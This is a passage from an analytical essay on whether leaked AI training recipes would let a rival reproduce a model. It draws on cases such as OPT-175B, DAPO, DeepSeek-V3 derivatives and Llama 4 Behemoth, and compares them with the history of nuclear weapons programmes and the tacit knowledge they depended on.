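Zhang and colleagues also found a way to tell this fault from a learning rate that is too high. At step 1,000, maximum attention scores were above about 1,800 in settings where noise caused divergence and above about 4,000 where the learning rate caused it. An engineer could follow that rule without experience of either fault, although the thresholds may not hold for other designs.

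QK-norm prevented every divergence, even at 70 per cent noise. A rival that copies a modern architecture is therefore protected against some mistakes in its own data pipeline. But noise still raised the loss on clean tokens in the runs that did not diverge, so a rival using QK-norm on dirty data could complete a stable run and still get a worse model. The noise in these experiments was artificial, and a filtered corpus is unlikely to contain nearly as much.

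### A mixture that looked best at small scale

The K2-Horizon team compared three mixtures made from the same sources. The web-heavy mixture was 36.8 per cent web text and 4.1 per cent instruction data, such as questions with model answers. The instruction-heavy mixture was 23.0 per cent web text and 13.1 per cent instruction data. The third mixture had extra mathematics.

In trial runs with 1.5 billion weights, the instruction-heavy mixture had the highest average score over 13 tests, at 40.5, and the web-heavy mixture had the lowest, at 36.6. The instruction-heavy mixture led at every evaluated checkpoint, so a team that trusted its trials would have chosen it.

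The K2 team tried to predict the result at full scale instead. For each mixture, it trained 33 models with between 36 million and 1.5 billion weights and fitted curves relating the loss to model size and training length. It extended those curves to the planned models and used earlier experiments to convert the predicted losses into test scores. For a model with 31.2 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, the web-heavy mixture had the highest predicted score, 57.4, and the instruction-heavy one the lowest, 55.1. According to the team, instruction data helps small models quickly but its benefit soon levels off, whereas a larger model keeps learning from the variety of web text.

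At full size, the team trained only the mixture predicted to be best, so nobody knows whether the order actually reverses. The prediction is for a model about 20 times the size of the largest trial model, trained on about 340 times as many tokens as the longest trial. The predicted order had already reversed at 3.6 billion weights, which suggests that longer training may matter as much as size.

If the prediction is right, a rival that copied the documented mixture would do better than one that carefully re-tuned it in small trials. The second rival's model would lose about two points, making it worse than the original but not ruining it. A rival that had to re-tune because it couldn't obtain one of the sources could have the same problem. It would need the prediction method as well as the percentages, and *K2-Horizon* describes both.

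### What a leak would need to include

The most useful thing for a rival to steal would be the finished training text, already shuffled and packed. The rival could then skip the whole pipeline, including gathering licensed sources and private crawls that it might be unable to collect again. But the text is also the largest thing to steal. The training data that the K2 team released takes up 21.6 terabytes and would take about 20 days to copy at 100 megabits per second, while a thief could copy the pipeline's code in minutes.

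If the rival had the code but not the data, it would need the names and dates of the crawls, every threshold, and the trained classifiers that score the pages. The classifiers are easy to overlook because they are small models whose weights may be stored outside the code repository. Without them, the rival couldn't follow an instruction to keep pages that score above 0.8. It could train its own classifier, but that classifier would select different pages.

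Random seeds matter much less for quality. In a replication for *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), researchers trained 36 models to compare three ways of selecting data. Changing the training seed typically moved the average test score by well under one percentage point and never changed which method won. The experiments were small, and seeds can still determine whether a particular run has a loss spike. The rival would also need the seeds to compare its run exactly with the original logs, and even then the K2 team's shuffle gives the same order only with the same input and configuration.

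The K2 team says open releases disclose data pipelines less often than any other part of model development, and its own release is a good test of how much a team can write down. It published the code for every pipeline, the thresholds, the mixtures, and most of the text it had built itself, including trillions of tokens generated by other models. Publishing that text matters because language models generate text partly at random, so a rival running the same code would get different text.

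The release still omits about 9.4 trillion tokens of public datasets and 1.9 trillion tokens of multilingual text that the team had prepared for the mixture. A rival could download most of this from the original publishers while it remains online, but one corpus in the Arabic text, assembled for an earlier family of models, may be harder to get. These gaps come from licences and missing files, not from skills the team was unable to describe.

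Judgement about data is harder to pass on in writing. The K2 team found that reading random documents was one of its most valuable practices, and it released the tool it used for this. It discovered that most of the mathematics problems with the longest solutions involved testing whether a large number was prime or finding its factors, though it had expected them to be the hardest problems. Such questions made up 4 per cent of the problems but 59 to 70 per cent of the solutions that ran over the length limit. Once the team had noticed this pattern, it could explain it in a few sentences to rivals using the same data, but a rival building new data would have to use the tool to find other oddities itself.

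## Teams that followed published AI recipes

Several teams have tried to follow a training recipe from a published paper, which is close to what the rival would try with stolen files. How far their results apply to the rival depends on how much the paper contained and what the team already knew.

### OPT-175B

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. Its paper gave the architecture and main hyperparameters and outlined the sources of the training text, but OpenAI released neither the training code nor the text. Meta set out to match GPT-3's size and performance, and released OPT-175B two years later. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes failures during training as well as the model's scores, and Meta also published its on-call engineers' logbook.

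Before training OPT, Meta's researchers had trained an ordinary model with 13 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion. They could also use Megatron, Nvidia's public code for splitting a model across chips. They still abandoned their first full-scale run and replaced it with a new series of runs. Live monitoring had shown major problems in the first run, according to the course notes *6 Infrastructure and platforms for training*. OPT had therefore failed by the standard of first-attempt success before anyone compared it with GPT-3.

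The 114-page logbook covers 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Hardware faults forced at least 35 manual restarts in those two months, and the team replaced more than 100 servers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were also 70 or more automatic restarts. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), reports more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period. Glenn Lockwood, in his notes *OPT-175B*, compares the arithmetic the model needed with the speed of the roughly 1,000 chips and concludes that they were training only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. These faults came from the cluster Meta was using, so better documents from OpenAI would not have prevented them.

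The loss also diverged several times. Meta kept the weights in FP16, which cannot represent numbers much smaller than 0.00000006, so very small gradients would have become zero. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss by a large factor before calculating the gradients and divide the factor out afterwards. When the gradients overflow, the code skips the step and lowers the factor. Meta's engineers noticed that the factor crashed towards zero when the loss diverged, so they went back to checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and resumed with a lower learning rate. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they returned to AdamW.

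It is hard to tell how much of this trouble came from gaps in the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had not explained how it dealt with instability, but it had published its peak learning rate, 0.00006. Meta used 0.00012, with a smaller batch. When the engineers lowered the rate to rescue the run, they moved back towards OpenAI's setting, so some of the divergences may have come from departing from the recipe.

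Meta's finished model, OPT, came fairly close to GPT-3. When the prompt included no worked examples, Meta's researchers found that OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 tasks and did worse on three. Results on the other three were erratic or hard to compare. When the prompt included examples, OPT did worse on average. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which compares 30 models under the same conditions, reports that OPT scored 29.4 per cent on reasoning problems written in ordinary language. The only text model that did better was one that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, which scored 65.1 per cent.

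Others judged OPT more harshly. *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023) defines success as matching the performance reported in the GPT-3 paper, and by that standard it counts OPT as a failure. Part of its evidence is that users preferred OpenAI's then-current models, but these had more training than the GPT-3 of 2020, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The essay also describes differences in training data that could plausibly explain a real gap. OpenAI filtered web pages with a quality classifier, while Meta did not. OpenAI also had about 500 billion tokens available, compared with Meta's 180 billion. Both models trained on 300 billion tokens, so OPT saw its text about 1.7 times on average.

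Meta's researchers also left out parts of the Pile, a public dataset, partly because they seemed to make gradients spike in a model with 1.3 billion weights. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI had faced the same problem. Someone who had stolen OpenAI's data pipeline would have known this and also had the classifier.

*BLOOM* (2022) describes another model of almost the same size, whose developers took their settings partly from their own experiments and partly from the GPT-3 paper. It was not strictly a copy, because they wanted a multilingual model. They had added an extra normalisation layer to stabilise early trials in FP16. They later moved to bfloat16, which copes better with large values, but kept the extra layer. According to the 2023 essay, later work showed that this layer makes models worse at tasks for which they are given no examples. If so, the team kept a harmful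 fix for a problem that bfloat16 had already solved. A rival working from somebody else's code could easily keep an unnecessary fix in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues at Meta explained why papers leave out so much. Developers change settings in the middle of a run and cannot afford to test each change separately, so they tend not to write about these changes. Other details seem too standard to mention, or the writers overlook them. For many such details, Zhang and colleagues refer readers to Meta's released code as the "final source of truth".

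### DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning

In January 2025, DeepSeek published its report on R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. The main technique was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes correct answers more likely. DeepSeek tried this on Qwen2.5-32B, a public model made by Alibaba, and reported a score of 47 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students.

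A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong started from the same public model as DeepSeek and used the algorithm DeepSeek had described, and its model scored 30. In *DAPO*, the team (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that DeepSeek's report may have left out critical details, and lists several other groups that had similar trouble. The team then made five changes and reached 50, using half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

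The algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times, here 16. Every answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The program then works out how much better or worse each answer was than the others:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones.

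The five changes had these effects, with each row including all the changes above it:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise long answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Drop problems with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |
| DeepSeek's reported result | 47 |

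The first and third changes concern length. The model could write at most 20,480 tokens, and the plain version counted any answer that hit the limit as wrong, even if its reasoning had been sound up to that point. The first change was to ignore such answers. The third added a penalty that is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at the limit, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

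The second change concerns clipping, a safeguard that in its standard form stops pushing a token's probability up in each round once it has risen by 20 per cent. This limit never affects a token with a probability of 0.9, because a 20 per cent rise would take it past 1, but it keeps a token at 0.01 from rising above about 0.012. Likely tokens therefore quickly become near-certain while unlikely ones gain little, and the model's answers to a problem eventually become nearly identical. Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 28 per cent, which lets an unlikely token become about twelve times as probable over ten rounds, rather than about six. They left the limit on decreases at 20 per cent, since loosening it would have let unlikely tokens disappear.

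Plain GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers. A token in a 10,000-token answer then counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, so long stretches of gibberish are barely penalized. Giving every token equal weight added only one point to the score, but the team found that it made training more stable.

The last change brought the largest gain. The team's program keeps drawing problems until it has a batch of 512, each with both right and wrong answers. When all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens more often as the model improves, so without this change the useful part of each batch would shrink.

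The five changes would fit on a page, and each takes little code. They look like relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, which people could write down but had not. Someone who stole DeepSeek's repository would have had whatever DeepSeek used, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it used any of them. The ByteDance team found its own way to close the gap, and the missing points may have had another cause, such as the set of training problems. The gain from each change also depends on the order in which the team made them. The competition has 30 problems, each worth about three points, so steps of one or two points may not mean much.

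The team was well placed to find the causes. Five of its members had just published a paper on why an older algorithm, PPO, collapses when models write long chains of reasoning. Another five had helped write verl, the project's training software. The team beat DeepSeek's results within two months of the R1 report.

Some of what Yu and colleagues describe is harder to copy than code. They write that small changes in data or settings can grow over a run into large differences in the result, and that carefully reasoned improvements often turn out differently from what they expected. The reward on training problems was a poor guide to scores on new ones, so they used other signs, such as the length of the answers and the spread of the model's probabilities, to tell whether a run was going wrong. Their paper lists these signs, but a newcomer would need to know which readings are normal, as with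 the monitors for pretraining.

The team also started from a finished base model and tested only the reinforcement learning stage. A failed run at that stage costs far less than a failed pretraining run, so the team could score 30 on its first attempt and still try again.

### Models built on DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3's weights and a detailed report on its architecture and training, but not its training text or full training code. About seven months later Moonshot AI, which had been training its own language models since 2023, released Kimi K2. K2 kept V3's overall layout but had 384 experts per layer instead of 256, half as many attention heads, and about a trillion weights in total, roughly 50% more than V3. Moonshot also replaced the optimizer and reported a training run without loss spikes.

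The flagship model of *K2-Horizon* also follows DeepSeek-V3's design for its expert layers. Like V3, it has 61 layers, the first three without experts, and the rest use one shared expert and eight selected ones for each token. For three smaller models, the K2 team copied the depth, width and number of attention heads from Alibaba's Qwen3, so it didn't have to search for good proportions and could concentrate its research on data and a few new components. In a comparison with four other open models from around the same time, some of them larger, the flagship came first or second on most agent and coding tests but was weaker at expert-level science. This team was also experienced, having released K2-V2 the year before.

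These are the clearest successes for published designs, and some involved a change of model size, which Marin found risky. They are weaker evidence that a whole recipe transfers, because Moonshot and the K2 team took the architecture but supplied their own data, schedules and training software. Most of the problems described in the previous sections arose in those parts.

Anyone who builds on V3 can also load its public weights into their own version of the architecture and check that it gives the right outputs, which a thief with only a recipe could not do. An engineer who has misread the report would find out in an afternoon. This check cannot catch faults in the training procedure, such as a badly chosen random seed, but it removes one source of silent bugs.

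### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, draws on work from several companies. Microsoft AI used the arrangement of attention layers from Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's tokenizer, and Nvidia's method of compressing data before sending it to the model's expert subnetworks. It left experts out of the first layer, as DeepSeek and Moonshot had done. It also reduced the experts' input from the planned 3,328 numbers to 3,072, because DeepEP, DeepSeek's public software for moving data between experts, requires a multiple of 512.

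MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025, and Microsoft found it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. Microsoft did not use distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. This makes the case unusually informative, because a team that trains on the original model's outputs learns from that model as well as from its documents.

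Microsoft, however, tested each choice on a scaling ladder of eight model sizes instead of trusting the published designs. The smallest model had 365 million weights active for each token (3.9 billion in total), and the largest had 35.6 billion (about a trillion in total). The number of layers determines the rest of the design. For instance, the width is the number of layers times 256/3, which gives 1,024 for 12 layers and 6,656 for 78.

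To compare a new design with the current one, the engineers first fit a curve to the current design's losses:

loss = A × C^(−α) + E

C is the amount of computing, and A, α and E are constants that the engineers estimate from the ladder. If the new design reaches some loss with computing C_new, the curve gives the amount C_old that the current design would need to reach the same loss. The efficiency gain is C_old / C_new, so anything above 1 favours the new design. The engineers also calculate the gain in training time, which can differ from the efficiency gain because some designs keep the chips busier than others.

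One of these tests concerned V3's layout, in which nearly every layer has experts, along with a shared expert that processes every token. Microsoft alternated layers with experts and layers without. When its engineers tried experts in every layer and added a shared one, the efficiency gain was 1.03 measured by computation but only 0.82 measured by time. The DeepSeek-like layout therefore needed slightly less computation to reach the same loss, but took about 22 per cent longer on Microsoft's system. A rival that copied V3 exactly onto that cluster would have built a good model more slowly than necessary.

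Developers of mixture-of-experts models use several methods to spread work evenly across the experts, and papers often compare the formulas. Microsoft found that the choice of formula hardly mattered as long as the program counted each expert's work over the entire batch, rather than separately on each group of chips. It also found that the best method could depend on whether the program discards tokens when an expert is full. A team that copied the best formula from a paper without matching those two conditions might not get the benefit.

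Most of the ladder's tests of the architecture used 100 to 200 tokens per active weight, whereas the full run used about 860. Those tests could all have missed a fault that appears only late in training, such as the drift that Chen and colleagues found in the output layer.

Microsoft AI already had experience with large models when it built MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft formed the group in 2024 under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and hired most of the staff of his start-up Inflection, which had trained its own large language models. It is unclear how many of them worked on MAI-Thinking-1. The group had also released an earlier large model, MAI-1-preview, in 2025. So MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a rich company with experienced leaders can catch up to a good standard using public knowledge and its own experiments, but not that it could have done so with new graduates.

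### Llama 4 Behemoth

Money, experience and access to competitors' papers are not always enough to get a model released. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights that was still in training, but it postponed the model and never released it. Meta had already trained OPT and three generations of Llama, and it had far more chips than DeepSeek.

SemiAnalysis blamed, among other things, a new attention design, how the model assigned tokens to experts, poor data from a new web crawl, and weak coordination between research groups. Meta has not confirmed this, though it fits the rumour about Llama 4 that Dwarkesh Patel repeated.

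If the diagnosis is right, Behemoth failed largely because of Meta's own choices. V3's report came out less than four months before the announcement, probably too late for Meta to have followed it from the start of the run. Behemoth is therefore weak evidence about how a rival would fare if it faithfully copied a finished design. It is better evidence that a full-scale run can fail, even with skilled engineers, when they change several things at once. A rival might also do this if it tried to improve on the recipe or could not obtain all of it.

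### Who the followers were

Every successful team here had already trained large models or had staff who had. These cases show that a written recipe can be enough for skilled teams, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would be enough without that skill.

In the simple model from earlier, the stronger team succeeds about 90 per cent of the time with good documents and 60 per cent with none, so its success is only 1.5 times as likely with good documents. The weaker team, which can solve only half of the problems by itself, succeeds about 35 per cent of the time with good documents but only about 0.1 per cent without them, so a single success would favour good documents by more than 300 to one. A report of one mediocre team training a frontier model from a paper would be stronger evidence than all the successes above, but there doesn't seem to be one.

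Part of the reason is that inexperienced teams rarely get the chance to try. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* ranks access to computing as the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, and expertise as the next. Computing and expertise tend to go together, because an organisation that can pay for thousands of chips can also pay for people who have used them, and investors would want it to hire them. Teams that try and fail also have little reason to publish. Meta's logbook is a rare public record of training problems, but Meta had a usable model to release with it.

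Deliberate copying is also uncommon. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* reports that, until OPT appeared, outsiders got access to the weights of GPT-3-like models mostly through groups doing their own incremental research. Strong teams usually want to improve on a published model, which is harder than copying it, so they make some mistakes that a faithful copy would avoid.

All of these teams also had less to work from than a full leak would provide. Meta had to guess at OpenAI's data filter, and the ByteDance team had to work out for itself how to raise its score from 30 to 50. A rival with the whole repository would therefore have less trouble than they did, at least if its cluster were similar. These teams' successes suggest that even the least detailed kind of recipe can be enough for an experienced team to get close to the original result.

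The K2 team's public release of K2-Horizon in November 2026 may make a better test possible. It is close to what a complete leak would contain, plus the weights. Someone could give everything except the weights to engineers (or AI agents) with no experience of large training runs and see whether they can train the 32-billion-weight model on the first attempt. Nobody appears to have done this yet, but the release is only a few weeks old.

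## Nuclear weapons: what designs and documents transferred

Several governments obtained another country's nuclear weapon designs from spies or allies, then had to build the weapon with few or none of the people who had made the original. Their programmes come closer to testing whether documents are enough on their own than anything AI developers have tried in public.

### MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument

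The central study of these programmes is a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They wrote it to challenge the common belief that the world can never uninvent nuclear weapons. Their argument has four steps:

1. Written knowledge that many people have copied and stored will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person and decays when nobody practises it, so it can die out.
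2. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge that is specific to that work.
3. If everybody stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody alive would have this knowledge.
4. People who then started again could not simply copy the surviving diagrams and instructions. They would have to recreate the missing skills, and there is no reason in principle why this should be easier the second time.

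Disarmament researchers still use the idea. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as one factor that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

Someone who steals the documents today is in much the same position as someone who finds them two generations later, because neither can question the people who wrote them. The argument therefore also applies to theft, if the second step is true.

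The original designers badly underestimated the job, which is part of the evidence for that step. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later its technical staff was about 3,000, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

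Los Alamos clearly needed more than nuclear physics. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the history suggests that some of the additional knowledge was tacit, but they admit that historians have not examined the history with this question in mind. All of the additional knowledge may instead have been in textbooks that metallurgists and engineers already used.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, most of them American. By the late 1980s designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers said that even the best programs only approximated reality. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released in a test came within 25 per cent of it. So they also relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which results to trust and which small changes to a weapon mattered. A newcomer with the right scientific background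 took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but could not, because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

Factories also depended on this judgement. When a part was slightly nicked or scratched, the factory could send a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the damage mattered. Designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system.

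Many of the people interviewed had a motive for saying all this. They opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that only experienced designers with regular tests could keep weapons reliable helped their case. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the programs, did not say that the programs were enough.

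A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error. One source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that much of the physics was "quite forgiving" in simpler designs. The interviews are therefore better evidence about improving an advanced weapon than about copying an old one.

The designers also recalled that during a voluntary pause in testing, which began in 1958 and lasted three years, staff came to trust their calculations more, especially younger staff whose senior colleagues had left. A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. The younger staff lacked a sense of how far to trust the computer programs, which were no worse than before.

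MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their conclusion. A country that starts again would know that the weapon is possible, and this alone saves effort. Britain's first test, for example, helped to persuade France that a bomb was within its means. Some of the tacit knowledge also exists outside weapons programmes, in civilian nuclear power and conventional arms. The step from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb seems to need less tacit knowledge, since three of the four countries that followed the United States took that step faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi also wrote in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that nothing in their research rules out a crude weapon made fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts.

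### The Soviet bomb

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description and diagram of the bomb the Americans were about to test. He had helped design parts of it. The Soviet programme received the papers but had nobody who had worked on the American programme.

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, received the papers later that year. His team already had its own design but decided it would be safer to copy a bomb that worked. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Officials questioned Khariton's request for 70 people, but he ended up needing many times that number. In 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as his deputy because the scientists knew too little about production. Much of the missing skill therefore came from elsewhere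 in Soviet industry, and none of it came from Los Alamos.

Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced experimental work, because his team had to repeat the Americans' calculations and experiments. He had good reason to stress his own team's achievement over the spy's. The papers certainly saved some effort. Together with an official history the American government published in 1945, they gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

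The first Soviet test, in 1949, worked. According to the people involved, the bomb differed only slightly from the original. But the team had spent years testing parts of the weapon separately, so the successful test alone makes the documents seem easier to transfer than they were.

The design was probably not the hardest thing to obtain. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention reports that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT, and scientists waiting for security clearance at the weapons laboratories, had drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents. These paper exercises suggest that competent outsiders could work out for themselves much of what a stolen diagram contains, but they offer little evidence about the engineering that occupied Khariton's team.

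### The British bomb

Britain had both documents and people. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, across the laboratory's divisions. When an American law ended the collaboration in 1946, they had to leave their written records behind, but they helped compile a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because he had kept some papers and remembered the work unusually well, having reported it to the Soviet Union.

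The British hoped the manual would let them copy the American bomb without repeating the work of Los Alamos. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principles, but they did not always know how to make it. No one on the team had seen every part of the work, and they had to repeat experiments whose numerical results were still in America.

The first plan for Britain's atomic research establishment, in 1944, called for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The team had changed the American design twice, the first time over safety concerns, and was still solving serious problems at what one history calls "the eleventh hour". The first test succeeded in October 1952, five years after the project began.

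Britain therefore took longer with experienced people than the Soviet Union had taken without them. Dennis points out in *The Less Apparent Component* (2013), a study published by the CIA, that both programmes started from the same source, since the British had Fuchs in person and the Soviets had his papers. Other differences between the programmes could explain why Britain took longer, so the comparison does not show that experienced people were worth very little. Stalin gave his bomb top priority, whereas other parts of the British state resisted releasing skilled staff. Britain also had less money for producing the nuclear material. If the Soviet Union had employed twenty veterans of Los Alamos, it might have finished sooner.

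### How much time copying saved

Two later programmes did not begin by copying. France had physicists who had worked on the American project, but only on producing nuclear material. Chinese scientists had limited help from Soviet weapons designers, whom they remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviets left in 1960, the Chinese learned something from shredded papers they had left behind. MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for all five programmes:

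| Country | Start to first test | Years | Began by copying a design | Had designers from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955–1964 | 9 | No | No |

If a design were most of what a country needed, the two countries that copied one should have built a bomb much faster than the Americans, but neither did. They were no slower than the two countries that started without a design to copy, although those two started later and could learn from more published work. Copying may have saved a good deal of time, but the table can't show this because we don't know how long the same country would have taken without a design.

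Another weakness of the dates is that every one of these countries had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually took far more people and money than designing the weapon. Nobody knows how long the Soviet team would have needed if it had received the material along with the papers. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore draw no conclusion about how many years the design work takes.

### Pakistan and A. Q. Khan's customers

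Pakistan's case may come closer to separating the two tasks. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a report that Pakistan still needed several years to master an important part of the design. One American official reportedly compared the design to a cookbook, and said that having one doesn't guarantee a cake "on the first try".

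According to news reports cited by Dennis, in 1982 China also supplied Pakistan with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. If so, a shortage of material cannot explain all of the delay. But the evidence is secondhand. Outsiders also can't tell exactly when Pakistan first had a working weapon, because it did not test one until 1998.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, through his work for the European company URENCO. He took this knowledge home, so Pakistan got a trained person as well as information. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology then spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

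Khan apparently promised Libya a complete, ready-to-run system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it and thinks Libya would have remained dependent on its supplier for every skill. He notes that Libya had already bought advanced Western weapons that its armed forces could not operate. His guess is reasonable but untested. The complete system does not appear to have arrived, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 for political reasons.

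Iran did better. It had plenty of information and all the materials it needed, according to Carrigan, but many of its centrifuges broke and its engineers had no idea why. The cause was an ordinary working habit among the technicians who assembled them. Nobody had thought to record the right method, though it would have taken only one sentence. The engineers found the cause by trial and error, losing some machines and probably weeks of work.

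Carrigan thinks programmes succeed or fail largely because of how states train their staff. States that succeed, or come close, almost never recruit foreigners for important work. They send their own scientists abroad to train, often at civilian laboratories, and then bring them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Iran had a good education system and sent many people to Russia and Pakistan.

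Her finding means that a country can succeed without foreign weapons designers and still have received a lot of tacit knowledge through people in neighbouring fields. Its success therefore does not show that the documents alone were enough for anyone who could read them.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American warheads. The United States stopped producing it in the early 1990s and dismantled the factory, then needed it again to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead. The government was trying to repeat its own work, so secrecy and rivalry between countries were not obstacles.

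GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, states that the weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left, though a small pilot plant remained.

The agency knew that relearning how to make Fogbank was one of the biggest risks to the programme. It planned to open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, and to practise at the pilot plant in the meantime. But it moved money away from the pilot plant and opened the factory about a year late. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

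The delay cost $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute in case those efforts failed, and $24 million on keeping an idle assembly plant ready.

The agency denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that rebuilding a complex factory always brings difficulties and that the retirements had made them worse. It also said that it had solved the problems and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The center reports that successful production resumed in spring 2008.

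Some commentators blame management more than lost skill. In another article, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised a newspaper story that used the delay as evidence of declining technical expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico argues in *Curating the Stockpile* that the laboratories only had to give Fogbank some priority. GAO supports part of this view. It found that the factory's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly.

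But the two explanations are compatible. The agency needed the two years because its experts had gone, and then lost one of those years to bad management. It had also made matters worse in 2000 by rejecting an easier substitute, partly because it was sure that it could make Fogbank again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

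Few records of the Fogbank process were kept, so the case is a poor test of whether a complete recipe works without the people who used it, though it is a popular example of a recipe failing without them. Much of what the agency had to relearn may have been knowledge the original staff could easily have written down. The case is better evidence that organisations keep worse records than they think, and don't notice the gaps until the people who filled them have left.

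### Small teams and centrifuges

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Thirteen of the twenty had built enrichment facilities without outside assistance, according to LobeLog's summary of his article, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*.

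The teams could also be small. The gaseous-diffusion plant that enriched uranium during the Second World War employed as many as 12,000 people. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant for a weapons programme, according to Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

This is strong evidence against any claim that nuclear skills pass only from master to apprentice. If thirteen countries did without a teacher, contact with earlier builders cannot have been essential, at least for a basic machine. It is weaker evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi, who said that recreating tacit knowledge would take work, not that it was impossible. The teams Kemp studied presumably did that work. His study also concerns producing nuclear material, whereas the designers' judgement concerned the weapon.

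Kemp argues more broadly that better tools, wider access to information and improved designs make the task easier over time. Dennis similarly says of laboratory techniques in general that manufacturers build more and more of the skill into equipment, so a buyer only has to learn to use the machine. The calculations that teams did by hand at Los Alamos now take an ordinary computer very little time. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that equipment and programs now on sale make the work easier, but they think the buyer still needs specialised skill.

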